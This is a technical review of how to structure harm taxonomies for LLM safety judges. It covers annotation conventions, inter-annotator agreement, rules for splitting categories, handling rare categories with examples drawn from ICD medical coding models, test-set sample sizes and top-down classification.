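Two categories can seem distinct from their definitions and still cause errors if the people who labelled the data followed a rule that the model doing the classifying was not given. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*) looked for such cases across 24 papers from leading conferences on language processing. They replaced each paper's classifier with the decision model Jev and gave it the paper's label definitions but no training examples. Jev did as well as the original method on 12 of 46 test sets and fell short on the other 34.

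They then assigned each shortfall a main cause. In 18 cases it was an annotation convention not stated in the label name, and in 4 it was a very large or opaque list of labels. In one case the probabilities were too coarse for the paper's method, and the other 11 had other or unclear causes.

In one dataset of implicit hate speech, annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, even without a call to violence. Jev applied the label according to its literal meaning and gave it to 85 posts, while 150 had it in the reference data. A better model could make the same mistake, since the label's name doesn't indicate the annotators' rule.

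Jev fell short on four hate or safety test sets, none with more than six labels, and Šuppa and Kopčan attribute all four shortfalls to conventions. For these sets, they also used 500 training examples and a separate validation set to search for better questions, and they fitted a simple statistical model to Jev's answers. The table gives macro-F1.

| Test set | Labels | Jev with definitions only | Jev with optimised questions | Original paper's method |
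|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate | 6 | 41.9 | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| HateXplain | 3 | 55.6 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| Latent Hate | 3 | 58.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 |
| LifeTox (unsafe advice) | 2 | 78.4 | 93.1 | 96.5 |

These lists are too short for their length to explain the errors. Adding labelled examples recovered much of the lost accuracy with no categories removed, although Jev may have learned more than the conventions from them, including how common each label is.

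To test this explanation, 65 sentences stating conventions were copied from the optimised questions into the original ones. Scores rose by 2.5 points on average, a real gain but much smaller than the 14.4 points added by the full optimised questions. Deleting the same sentences from the optimised questions lowered scores by 1.3 points, too little to rule out chance. Unstated conventions are therefore part of the problem, but writing them down as single sentences fixes only a small share of it.

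Examples may convey a category's boundary better than a definition does. When Seo and colleagues gave GPT-4o definitions of the eight information-seeking classes in TACOS, it classified 50.5% of queries correctly. Adding 10 labelled examples to the prompt raised this to 69.9%, though GPT-4o is an old model and the gain levelled off after about 10 examples. Category names also matter, because Jev sometimes follows an option's name rather than its definition, which Šuppa and Kopčan list as a possible source of further errors. If a policy uses "incitement" in an unusual sense, it would be better to rename the category.

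The counts of 18 for overlap and unclear boundaries and 4 for long lists are not a reliable measure of how much damage each does. A language model drafted the causes, and the author who checked them changed 7 of the 34. Most of the test sets had short lists, so few shortfalls could have come from length. Jev fell short on all five test sets with more than 300 possible labels, and the authors attributed two of those shortfalls to conventions. Jev typically reached 87% of the original method's score with ten or fewer possible answers, and 61% with a hundred or more.

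The length of the list is a serious difficulty in its own right when there are hundreds of categories, but with the 14 to 30 common in harm policies, unclear boundaries between categories are the more likely cause of errors. At that size, rewriting the definitions of two easily confused categories should come before deleting distinct ones.

### How well people and models agree

If trained people can't agree on which category applies, an automated judge's choice of category can't be reliable either, because there is no settled answer for it to match. Human agreement therefore sets a rough limit on how reliably a judge can apply a finer taxonomy.

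Rowe and colleagues' Reddit taxonomy has 12 broad categories and 47 narrower ones, which makes 59 possible labels. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, labelled the posts. Two researchers then independently checked 60 of them, which had 129 labels in total, and judged whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct. They agreed on 43 of the 60 posts (71.7%). With so few posts, the true agreement rate could easily be ten points higher or lower. Rowe and colleagues attribute the disagreements to vague posts and the fluid boundaries between harms.

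This figure probably makes the taxonomy look better than it is. The researchers were reviewing labels the model had already chosen, which is easier than choosing from all 59 unaided. After discussing their disagreements, they judged 89.2% of the model's labels correct, which doesn't account for categories the model missed. The DiagSafe experts agreed far more often, but they only had to mark responses as safe or unsafe.

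#### Deeper levels of a taxonomy

A hierarchy lets researchers measure agreement between annotators at each level. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* for software engineering taxonomies, which cover topics such as coding errors and bug reports. Their annotators were three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, so the results measure agreement among models rather than people. Each model chose one category at the lowest level, which determined its categories at the levels above.

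Two annotators who choose the same lowest category also agree on every category above it, so raw agreement cannot rise at deeper levels of the hierarchy. Nakashima and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha can rise at deeper levels because chance agreement is lower when there are more categories.

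In taxonomies written by human experts, agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, was usually lower for finer categories. For causes of unreliable builds, alpha dropped from 0.76 among 7 top-level categories to 0.56 among 29 lower-level ones. For a four-level taxonomy with 69 lowest-level categories, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43. Alpha was lower at the bottom level than at the top in five of the seven taxonomies with more than one level. It was slightly higher in the other two, which covered errors in code. Agreement on those two was poor even at the top level (0.56 and 0.41) because annotators had to infer the type of error from the code itself.

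The team also found that machine-generated taxonomies that scored better for non-overlapping categories had higher agreement at the lowest level, with a modest correlation of 0.31. The number of categories relative to the human-written taxonomy had no significant correlation with agreement. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing the effects of overlap and size, and it favours reducing overlap. But the correlation doesn't prove cause, and the generated taxonomies were meant to match the human-written ones in size, so sizes within a dataset often varied little.

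#### Some harms are harder to judge than others

Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared six language-model judges on two groups of requests. One group contained requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other covered more overt harms, including violence, self-harm and crime.

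The judges first rated each request as safe, unsafe or "dual-use", meaning it could serve good or bad purposes. For overt harms, no judge rated more than 7.1% of requests as safe. For regulated advice and automated decisions, the share rated safe ranged from 12.7% with Gemma to 80.9% with Llama. Gemma rated most of these requests as "dual-use", which the authors consider reasonable.

They next tested whether each judge gave the same verdict on a response after it was translated into five other languages. When judging whether the response was safe, five of the six judges had a higher alpha for overt harms than for regulated advice and decisions (Gemini's was 0.80 against 0.46). The sixth, GPT-4o mini, gave every response in the regulated group the same verdict, so its alpha for that group was undefined.

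Four of the six judges, however, had higher raw agreement for the regulated group than for overt harms, meaning they repeated their verdict more often. Command-A repeated its verdict 98.7% of the time on the regulated group, but its alpha was 0.09 because it gave nearly every response the same verdict, so chance alone would produce almost as many matches. The translation test therefore doesn't show which group the judges handle more consistently. The gap between judges on the original requests is better evidence that regulated advice is harder to classify.

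That gap may reflect a missing rule as much as poor judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the responses in the regulated group as unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges mostly accepted the advice. A company could settle this by stating in its policy what its chatbot may say about loans or medicines. Dividing "regulated advice" into more subcategories would leave the same question open in each one.

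### What fine categories are good for

Fine categories are still useful before and after the judge makes its decision. HaloGuard (2026) uses them to generate training data and to find where its classifier fails, though the classifier itself only labels text as harmful or not. The detailed list ensures that the training data covers many kinds of harm, and it lets a tester see, for example, that the classifier misses requests about forged documents more often than other harmful requests. SingGuard's fine-grained risk types serve a similar purpose.

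Narrow categories can also reveal problems that need different solutions. Rowe and colleagues found about 74,000 posts about privacy, which their taxonomy divides into four kinds. Some people worried that private chats would leak, and others objected to companies training models on their data. One poster had watched a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot, and the company then changed its rules on AI tools. A clearer opt-out setting would help people who object to training, but it wouldn't have stopped the colleague from pasting the records.

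Trend analysis can tolerate more errors than enforcement can. If a model confuses two types of privacy complaint in 10% of posts, a monthly chart may still show the right trend, as long as the error rate stays stable. In a live system, the same confusion affects individual users' cases. A company can therefore keep detailed labels in its test data and reports while giving the model a shorter list. It can easily merge detailed labels later, but it would have to reread the cases to split a broad one.

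### When to split a category

Before splitting one of the judge's harm categories in two, a policy team can ask whether it would respond differently to each part and whether trained people can tell the parts apart.

Responding differently might mean blocking one category and answering the other with a warning, sending cases to another team, or reporting them as the law requires. Separating the two metformin questions is useful because the chatbot needs different information to answer each one safely. A clinical chatbot that blocks all nine kinds of hate speech has no need to distinguish them, but some of those distinctions could be useful to a social network that sends threats against a religious group to a specialist team. Because the useful distinctions depend on the product, a company that copies another's taxonomy may copy some it doesn't need.

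To test whether people can tell the parts apart, the team can have at least two trained reviewers separately sort about 200 texts from the existing category, including borderline ones, using only the written definitions. If they agree on 85% of the texts, the margin of error is about five points either way. The reviewers should choose labels themselves, since checking a model's suggestions tends to inflate agreement. The team should also correct for chance agreement. If 90% of the texts belong to one part, two reviewers who each assign 90% of texts to it at random will agree 82% of the time.

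| | Reviewers can tell the parts apart | Reviewers often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **The response differs** | Split the category | Rewrite the definitions, add borderline examples and test again; until then, send unclear cases to a person |
| **The response is the same** | Keep one category for the judge, and use the finer labels in test data or reports if they are useful | Keep one category |

The hardest case is a distinction that reviewers can't make reliably but that matters too much to ignore, such as whether a text is a joke about violence or a real threat. The texts on which reviewers disagreed are the best material for revising the distinction, because each one shows a choice that the policy has left to the reader. The team can decide those cases, add the decisions to the policy as rules or examples, and repeat the test with new reviewers and new texts. If agreement stays low, the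 text alone may not contain enough information, and the judge may need the rest of the conversation or the user's history.

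## Rare categories and models that learn from the hierarchy

Splitting a category also divides its examples, so a taxonomy with many narrow categories usually has a long tail of rare ones. Even a fairly short list can have this problem. In *Automated ICD Classification of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Ortega, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) sorted descriptions of psychiatric diagnoses into 85 codes, about as many as the finest level of DiagSafe or SingGuard contains, and 29 of those codes made up 80% of all uses.

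In a very long list, most codes have few examples. In *CoLa-ICD*, Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026) counted training examples for about 26,000 codes in MIMIC-IV, the newer version of the MIMIC hospital database, and found that three-quarters of the codes had ten or fewer. The older version, MIMIC-III, uses an earlier edition of the ICD and contains about 8,900 codes, and examples are distributed across them in a similar way.

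A hierarchy might help with rare categories because it links each one to more common categories of the same kind. Medical coding researchers have built this idea into their models in several ways, mostly by adding to one standard design.

### How a trained classifier assigns codes

*PLM-ICD* (Huang, Tsai and Chen, 2022) introduced the classifier that Motzfeldt and colleagues still used as their main baseline in 2025. Like the BERT classifiers trained on TACOS, PLM-ICD learns from labelled examples and does not use the codes' definitions. It processes a new note in five steps.

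1. It cuts the note into segments that its language model can read. Such models typically take up to 512 tokens at a time, while the average MIMIC-III note has about 2,000.
2. The language model, which its developers trained on medical text, turns each token into a vector, a row of numbers that represents the token's meaning in context. PLM-ICD joins the vectors from all segments into one matrix, H.
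3. For each code, it gives every token in the note a weight. The weights for a code add up to one. The formula is A = softmax(W tanh(VH)), where V and W are learned matrices and each code has its own row of W.
4. It uses these weights to average the token vectors, which produces a separate summary of the note for each code. Dᵢ is the summary for code *i*.
5. It compares this summary with a learned vector for the code, Lᵢ, and converts the result into a probability, pᵢ = sigmoid(Lᵢ · Dᵢ). It assigns every code whose probability exceeds a threshold.

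Researchers call steps 3 and 4 label-wise attention. These steps let the model use one sentence of the note for the respiratory failure code and another for the hypertension code.

Label-wise attention matters more as the list of codes grows. Huang and colleagues compared LAAT, an earlier network with label-wise attention, with a BERT model that summarised the whole note in a single vector. On the 50 most common codes, LAAT had a micro-F1 of 71.5% and BERT 65.4%. On all 8,921 codes, LAAT scored 57.5% and BERT 40.9%. The two models differ in other ways too, so attention may not explain the whole gap. Even LAAT had a macro-F1 of only 9.9% on the full list, so it failed on most of the codes.

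### Why rare labels lose out

Each code has its own row of W and its own vector Lᵢ, and the classifier can learn which words indicate a code only from notes that carry it. If a code has five examples, the classifier has to learn from five long notes which of their thousands of words matter.

The training objective makes this worse. PLM-ICD and most later models minimise the binary cross-entropy loss:

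L = −(1/C) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here C is the number of codes, and yᵢ is 1 if code *i* is correct for the note and 0 if it isn't. Common codes dominate the loss, although the formula appears to treat all codes equally. If one code appears in 30% of MIMIC-III's 47,723 training notes and another in only five notes, a model that has learned only how frequent each code is will have an average loss of about 0.61 on the common code and 0.001 on the rare one. Learning to predict the common code perfectly would therefore reduce the loss nearly 600 times as much as learning to predict the rare one perfectly.

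Training also proceeds in small batches. *A General Knowledge Injection Framework for ICD Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used eight notes per batch, so one pass through the data takes about 6,000 batches. A code with five examples appears in at most five of them, and in the others the model learns only to give it a low probability. As Motzfeldt and colleagues point out, the resulting classifier doesn't assign rare codes often enough, and it can't assign codes that were absent from its training data.

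Developers can give rare labels more weight in the loss. Ortega and colleagues based the weight on the ratio of negative to positive examples, using an exponent to reduce it. For a code with five examples among 47,723 notes, the ratio is about 9,500, and an exponent of 0.5 would reduce it to about 98. A larger weight gives the five notes more influence on training, but it adds no information about what other notes with that code look like. Ortega and colleagues found that uncommon diagnoses remained difficult to classify.

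The decision threshold is another obstacle. Cheng and colleagues used a single threshold for all codes, choosing the value between 0.1 and 0.9 that gave the highest micro-F1 on a validation set. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) describes the same procedure for its trained classifiers. Because common codes dominate micro-F1, they determine the threshold. A classifier might give real cases of a rare category a probability of 0.15 and almost all other texts less than 0.01. Such a classifier has learned to recognise the category, but with a threshold of 0.3 it would never assign the category.

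A separate threshold for each category would solve that problem if there were enough cases to set it. A code that appears five times in MIMIC-III's training notes would appear an average of 0.17 times in the usual validation set of 1,631 notes, so most such codes would have no examples there for tuning a threshold.

Many rare codes would go undetected even with better thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that a randomly chosen note with the code scores higher than a randomly chosen note without it. PLM-CA, a later version of PLM-ICD with a different attention step, has an average AUC of 0.92 across the MIMIC-IV codes. If one note in 10,000 carries the code, an AUC of 0.92 means that about 800 other notes will score higher on average, and any threshold low enough to flag the correct note will flag those too.

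### Scores by number of training examples

Cheng and colleagues grouped the MIMIC-IV codes by their number of training examples and measured the micro-F1 of four models within each group. PLM-CA learns only from labelled notes. MSMN adds synonyms for each code, and GKI-ICD adds both synonyms and the hierarchy. The fourth model, CoLa-ICD, is the team's own.

| Training examples per code | Number of codes | PLM-CA | MSMN | GKI-ICD | CoLa-ICD |
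|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 | 480 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| 101–500 | 1,067 | 0.425 | 0.451 | 0.466 | 0.498 |
| 51–100 | 960 | 0.273 | 0.354 | 0.398 | 0.426 |
| 11–50 | 3,906 | 0.153 | 0.272 | 0.303 | 0.359 |
| 1–10 | 19,532 | 0.023 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.204 |

PLM-CA almost never gets the rarest codes right. CoLa-ICD scores about nine times as high on them, but its F1 of 0.204 is still poor. If its precision and recall were equal, about four in five of its assignments would be wrong and it would miss about four in five of the real cases. On the most common codes, the two models' F1 scores differ by only 0.061. An overall micro-F1 mostly reflects those common codes, so it would hide most of CoLa-ICD's improvement on the rare ones.

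This pattern was already known in medical coding. In *Automated Medical Coding on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV*, Edin, Junge and colleagues (2023) reran the leading models of the time under identical conditions and found that all of them performed poorly on rare codes, while note length made little difference. According to Motzfeldt and colleagues' summary of the study, a code's F1 rose with the logarithm of its number of examples until about 100, then levelled off. Below that point, going from 10 examples to 20 helped about as much as going from 40 to 80.

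Scores don't level off in the same way in the newer table, where PLM-CA scores 0.273 on codes with 51 to 100 examples and 0.598 on those with more than 500. The two studies used different sets of codes and different averages, so 100 examples is at best a rough target for a new category. In both studies, the first few dozen examples matter a great deal.

The absolute number of examples probably matters more than the imbalance. Seo and colleagues found that skewed training data did little harm with 21 classes and about 10,500 examples. Models that generate codes as text also do badly across the full list. In *Beyond ICD Codes* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model of this kind reached a macro-F1 of only 12% on MIMIC-IV.

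Macro-F1 scores from different papers are not always comparable, however. Edin and colleagues found that earlier work had calculated macro-F1 in a way that halved the score. A code with no cases in the test set has no meaningful F1, so when thousands of codes are that rare, the average depends heavily on whether researchers count them as zeros or leave them out.

### Ways to build the hierarchy into a model

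A rare diagnosis is often related to a more common one, and the two may share symptoms, treatments and vocabulary. A model given this relationship could apply some of what it learned about one to the other. The hierarchy also contains information about which codes rarely occur together. *HyperCore* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "acute laryngitis without mention of obstruction" (464.00) and "acute laryngitis with obstruction" (464.01), which a patient will seldom have together.

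#### Passing information along a graph

MSATT-KG, a 2019 model by Xie and colleagues, treats the hierarchy as a graph in which each code has a link to its parent. Every code starts with a vector, and the model repeatedly mixes each vector with those of its neighbours. The standard formula for one round is:

V′ = ρ(D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2) V W)

The rows of V are the code vectors. A has a 1 where two codes are linked and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I keeps part of each code's own vector, and D scales the result so that codes with many links don't dominate. W is a matrix of learned weights, and ρ is a simple non-linear function.

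After one round, the vector for acute laryngitis (464.0) includes information from both of its children. After a second round, each child's vector includes some information from the other. A rare code can therefore benefit from the examples of a common sibling. But mixing also makes the siblings' vectors more alike, and the classifier still has to distinguish them.

#### Placing the codes in hyperbolic space

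HyperCore represents the hierarchy by position. It places every code inside a ball, with broad categories near the centre and specific ones near the edge, and measures the distance between two points **u** and **v** with the formula for hyperbolic space:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

The denominator shrinks towards zero near the edge, so distances there become very large. The shortest path between two points near the edge therefore bends towards the centre, much as the path between two leaves of a tree runs through a shared branch. If two points lie in perpendicular directions from the centre, each 99% of the way to the edge, the shortest path between them is 71% as long as the route through the centre in ordinary geometry and 93% as long in hyperbolic space.

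Training moves each code closer to its parent than to unrelated codes. To classify a note, HyperCore places it in the same space as the codes, measures its distance to each code, and combines the distances with evidence from a second graph. This graph links codes that often occur in the same patient, such as acidosis and respiratory failure.

#### Training on siblings as wrong answers

KEPTLongformer, a 2022 model by Yang and colleagues, uses the hierarchy to make siblings easier to tell apart. By Cheng and colleagues' account, its training treats two synonyms for the same code as a matching pair and related codes in the hierarchy as non-matching pairs. The usual loss for this kind of training, which CoLa-ICD also uses, is:

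L = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the similarity to the right answer, the sum covers the right answer and all the wrong ones, and τ is a small constant. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right code has a similarity of 0.8, one sibling has 0.7, and a hundred unrelated codes have 0.1 each. The sibling then contributes 25% of the sum, and the hundred unrelated codes contribute 6% altogether. Training therefore mostly separates the right code from its sibling, which is the hardest distinction for the model. Researchers call wrong answers like the sibling hard negatives.

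MSATT-KG's graph makes related codes more alike so that they can share examples, whereas KEPTLongformer pushes them apart so that the model doesn't confuse them. The better choice depends on whether a rare category is misclassified mainly because it has too few examples or because the model confuses it with a common neighbour.

*Towards Semi-Structured Automatic ICD Coding via Tree-based Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes KEPTLongformer as barely practical to train because of its size and very long input.

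#### Writing the hierarchy into the label text

GKI-ICD, the model by Zhang and colleagues, takes in the hierarchy as text, without a graph or special geometry. For each training note, a program looks up the codes that human coders assigned. It replaces each code's official description with a randomly chosen synonym and adds the names of the groups above the code. For septicaemia (038.9), these groups are "other bacterial diseases" and "infectious and parasitic diseases". The program then shuffles the codes and joins their texts into one short document, which the team calls a guideline.

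The model trains on the note and the guideline together, with the loss:

L = L_raw + L_guide + λL_sim

The first term measures errors on the real note, and the second measures errors on the guideline. The third, weighted by λ, is smaller when the model forms similar summaries of a code from the two texts. The guideline gives each rare code an extra, very clear example because it contains no family history or other irrelevant detail. The method uses guidelines only in training, so it adds no computation when the model classifies new notes.

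The same information can help produce more examples. *Synthetic Clinical Notes for Rare ICD Codes* (2025) gives a language model the description, synonyms, parent category and siblings of a rare code, and asks it to write a hospital summary for a patient with that diagnosis. For a rare harm category, the prompt could similarly list the neighbouring categories so that the generated examples belong to the rare category and not to one of its neighbours.

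### How much of the gain comes from the hierarchy

CoLa-ICD does best on rare codes, and it doesn't use the ICD hierarchy. It starts with the official description of each code, then adds synonyms from a medical dictionary and phrases written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, such as abbreviations and informal expressions. A graph links each code to the ten codes whose co-occurrence with it most exceeds chance. Its hard negatives are the incorrect codes whose vectors are most similar to the evidence in the note, wherever they are in the hierarchy.

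Cheng and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The table shows the effect on codes with 1 to 10 training examples.

| Version of CoLa-ICD | Micro-F1, MIMIC-III | Micro-F1, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.194 | 0.204 |
| Official descriptions only, no added terms | 0.153 | 0.155 |
| Descriptions and dictionary synonyms | 0.168 | 0.171 |
| Descriptions and Gemini's phrases | 0.173 | 0.173 |
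| No training with hard negatives | 0.167 | 0.173 |
| No co-occurrence graph | 0.174 | 0.181 |

The added terms made the largest difference. A note may say "former smoker" or "quit tobacco" where the official description says "history of tobacco use". A model can learn these variants from hundreds of examples, but five examples may not include the variant it needs. In one case, CoLa-ICD linked "actual drinking of bleach" to a rare code for poisoning by a caustic substance, while GKI-ICD missed the code.

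A further test suggests that the model relies on such phrases. When the team deleted the five tokens the model weighted most for each rare code, the code's probability fell by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.037 when they deleted five random tokens.

These ablations don't explain the whole improvement over PLM-CA. With official descriptions alone, CoLa-ICD still scores 0.155 on the rarest MIMIC-IV codes, while PLM-CA scores 0.023. CoLa-ICD also uses a different language model (SapBERT, trained to match medical synonyms) and a different form of attention. No ablation in the study separates the effects of those two changes.

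Cheng and colleagues argue, based on earlier work, that fixed distances in the hierarchy help little with rare codes because models still confuse them with similar common ones. Their own model did comparatively well on rare codes without the ICD hierarchy, but they did not test whether adding it would help further.

The other medical results don't isolate the effect of the hierarchy either, because the models that use it also add other information. HyperCore adds co-occurrence data, KEPTLongformer adds synonyms, and GKI-ICD adds synonyms and extra training texts. On the rarest codes, GKI-ICD scores 0.127, while MSMN, which uses synonyms but no hierarchy, scores 0.095. The hierarchy could account for some of that gap, but the two models also differ in other ways.

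There is little sign in HyperCore's scores of a special benefit for rare codes. Cao and colleagues compared it with CAML, an earlier model with label-wise attention. On all 8,921 MIMIC-III codes, macro-F1 rose from 0.088 to 0.090, which is less than the variation between HyperCore's training runs. On the 50 most common codes, it rose from 0.532 to 0.609. If the hierarchy mainly helped rare codes, the larger gain should have been on the full list.

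Poor baselines can also make a new method look better than it is. Edin and colleagues found that several published models had underperformed because of weak settings and badly sampled test data.

An experiment that changes only the hierarchy would avoid these difficulties. *Hierarchical Modeling of ICD Codes in EHR Foundation Models* (2026) does this by training eight versions of a model, one for each combination of three hierarchy levels switched on or off, including one with no hierarchy. The task is different, because the models take a patient's past diagnosis codes as input rather than clinical notes. A safety team that trains its own guard model could use the same design, and would need only four versions for a two-level harm taxonomy.

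### Structured and flat models outside medicine

*Revisiting Hierarchical Text Classification* (Plaud, Labeau and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of the hierarchy. It compares recent models designed for hierarchies with simple classifiers on four public datasets. All the classifiers used the same BERT language model to process the text.

Two of the simple classifiers differ only in whether they use the hierarchy. The flat one, a leaf softmax, divides the probability among all the lowest-level categories at once. The structured one, a conditional softmax, divides it among the children of each category:

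P(child | text, parent) = exp(s_child) / Σ exp(s_sibling)

The sum covers the child and all its siblings, and each s is a score that the model calculates from the text. To get the probability of a lowest-level category, the model multiplies the probabilities along the path to it. For example, the probability of "bulldog" might be the probability of "animal", times the probability of "dog" given "animal", times the probability of "bulldog" given "dog". The model calculates the probability of every path, so it doesn't have to choose one broad group first.

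In two of the datasets, each text follows a single path through the hierarchy. WikiVitals contains Wikipedia articles in a hierarchy up to six levels deep, with 953 lowest-level categories. About half of all its categories have fewer than ten examples. Web of Science contains scientific abstracts in two levels, with 134 lowest-level categories, and nearly all of its categories have at least 40 examples. The table gives macro-F1 over all levels.

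| Model | Uses the hierarchy | WikiVitals | Web of Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate yes-or-no decisions | No | 45.6% | 81.2% |
| Leaf softmax | No | 51.5% | 80.0% |
| Conditional softmax | Yes | 53.8% | 80.3% |
| Conditional softmax, adjusted for frequency | Yes | 54.4% | 80.1% |
| HGCLR | Yes | 44.9% | 80.0% |
| HiTIN | Yes | 51.7% | 81.5% |

On WikiVitals, the hierarchy raised macro-F1 by 2.3 points and micro-F1 by 2.7 points over the leaf softmax. On Web of Science, the difference in macro-F1 was too small to distinguish from chance. The two flat methods differed from each other by 5.9 points in macro-F1 on WikiVitals, which is more than the hierarchy added. A structured model may therefore beat a flat model by a few points only because that flat model was a poor choice.

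HGCLR and HiTIN use the hierarchy in more complicated ways but gained little from it. HGCLR scored lower than the simplest flat classifier on both datasets. The clearest exception was HBGL, another complex model. It scored 70.2% on RCV1, a collection of news stories, compared with 66.5% for the simplest flat classifier. HBGL needed too much memory to run on WikiVitals.

Plaud and colleagues then removed all levels of the WikiVitals hierarchy below the second, which left 120 categories that were still imbalanced. The conditional softmax and the separate yes-or-no decisions now both scored 78.4%, while HiTIN scored 79.6%. The advantage of the conditional softmax therefore came from the deeper levels, where categories are narrower and rarer.

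Most harm taxonomies look more like the shortened version, with two levels and fewer than 120 categories. These results suggest that building the hierarchy into a guard model trained on such a taxonomy would add about a point at best. The gain could be larger for a taxonomy with four or more levels and very few examples at the lowest level.

The frequency adjustment in the table is a simple way to help rare categories. During training, it adds the logarithm of each category's frequency among its siblings to the category's score. This favors common categories, so the model has to learn stronger scores for rare ones to compensate. On WikiVitals, the adjustment significantly improved results for the rarest 30% of categories. The original form of the method works with a flat list of categories and doesn't need a hierarchy.

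### How many test cases a rare category needs

Rare categories also make it difficult to tell whether any of these methods helped. Suppose a test set contains 10 real cases of a rare harm and the judge catches 8. Its measured recall is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) runs from 49% to 94%, so the judge might miss half of all such cases or hardly any. The table shows how the interval narrows with more cases.

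| Real cases in the test set | Cases caught | Measured recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 80% | 75% to 84% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 80% | 77% to 82% |

A perfect score on 10 cases doesn't prove much either, since the interval then starts at 72%.

Comparing two judges on the same few cases is just as uncertain. Suppose the old judge catches 6 of 10 and the new one catches the same 6 plus 2 more. If two equally good judges disagreed on two texts, both disagreements would favor the same judge half the time. The new judge would need to catch at least six texts that the old one missed, and miss none that the old one caught, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

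Cheng and colleagues note that scores for rare codes depend on which cases ended up in the training and test data. They trained each model with ten random seeds. Averaging over these runs reduces the effect of luck in training but not the effect of the data split, because every run is tested on the same handful of cases for each rare code.

Their frequency table is much more reliable than any single code's score, because each row pools the results for hundreds or thousands of codes. A safety team can pool its rare categories in the same way on a smaller scale. Twenty rare categories with 10 cases each give 200 cases, enough to see whether a new judge handles rare harms better in general. Like micro-F1, the pooled score can hide a complete failure on one category, so the team still has to read the missed cases category by category.

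For the most serious harms, a pooled score isn't enough, and the team has to collect more cases. If a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 texts, a random sample would need a million texts to contain about 100 cases, so teams usually search for cases by keyword or write them. These cases may be easier to recognise than real ones, because people who want to avoid detection don't use the obvious words. A test set should include the real cases the team already has, scored separately.

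False alarms are easier to measure because harmless texts are plentiful. For a rare harm, even a very low false alarm rate matters. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other texts. Among 10,000 texts with one real case, it will make on average about ten false flags and 0.8 correct ones, so about 93% of its flags will be wrong. That may be acceptable for a category such as radiological weapons if a person reviews every flag, but it probably isn't if a flag automatically suspends a user's account.

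## Choosing a broad group first, then a category within it

A judge can also use a hierarchy while it classifies a text, choosing a broad group in one call and a category within it in the next. This keeps the list of options in each call short. It requires a policy arranged in groups but no training on rare categories.

### The procedure

Top-down classification takes up to four steps.

1. The judge reads the text with a short description of each broad group. It names the group that fits or answers that none does.
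2. If no group fits, the text counts as harmless and the process stops.
3. Otherwise, the judge reads the text again with the definitions of the categories in the chosen group. It picks one or answers that none applies.
4. If the taxonomy has more levels, the judge repeats step 3 until it reaches the lowest.

A multi-label judge can name several groups in step 1, and a program then merges the results from each. A single-label judge can also keep its two most likely groups and choose among the categories of both, in case its first choice of group is wrong.

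The exit in step 2 saves most of the tokens, because most texts are harmless. Suppose a policy has six groups of ten categories, and each group or category takes 300 tokens to describe. A flat judge processes 18,000 tokens of policy for every text. A top-down judge processes 1,800 tokens for the groups and another 3,000 for each text that goes on to step 3. If 8% of texts go on, the average is 2,040 tokens. *SingGuard*'s hybrid mode has a similar exit. The model first outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" and stops there if its confidence is high.

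The exit also makes the binary verdict depend on six short group descriptions. If the description of the fraud group doesn't mention forged documents, the judge may wrongly clear a request for a fake passport at step 2. At step 3, the judge can still clear a harmless text that it wrongly placed in a group, but it can't catch a harmful text that it cleared at step 2.

A judge that checks every group avoids the risk of choosing the wrong one first. In one experiment, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* divided its nine unsafe labels into sexual, graphic and hostile groups and made one model call per group. It did this because ten labelled examples per label would not have fitted in a single prompt for the open-weight models. However, checking every group saves no calls on harmless texts and gives each of them three chances of being wrongly flagged.

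### How accurate the first choice has to be

As a hypothetical example, suppose a judge has 60 categories in six groups of ten. It picks the right group for 92% of harmful texts, and when it does, it picks the right category 85% of the time. If the judge considers the categories in two groups instead of one, it is more likely to include the right group, but it then has to choose among 20 categories and makes more mistakes.

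| Groups followed | Right group included | Right category, given the right group | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 85% | 78% |
| Two | 98% | 82% | 80% |

Following one group is therefore more accurate than using a flat judge only if the flat judge is right less than 78% of the time. Following two groups raises that threshold to 80%. A judge that follows all six groups and chooses from their combined categories is choosing from the same list as the flat judge.

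A flat judge's accuracy also breaks down into these two parts, because the right category is always in the right group. A top-down judge will probably choose the right group less often, because it chooses before it has read the definitions of the categories in each group. To match the flat judge's overall accuracy, it then has to be better at choosing the category within the right group.

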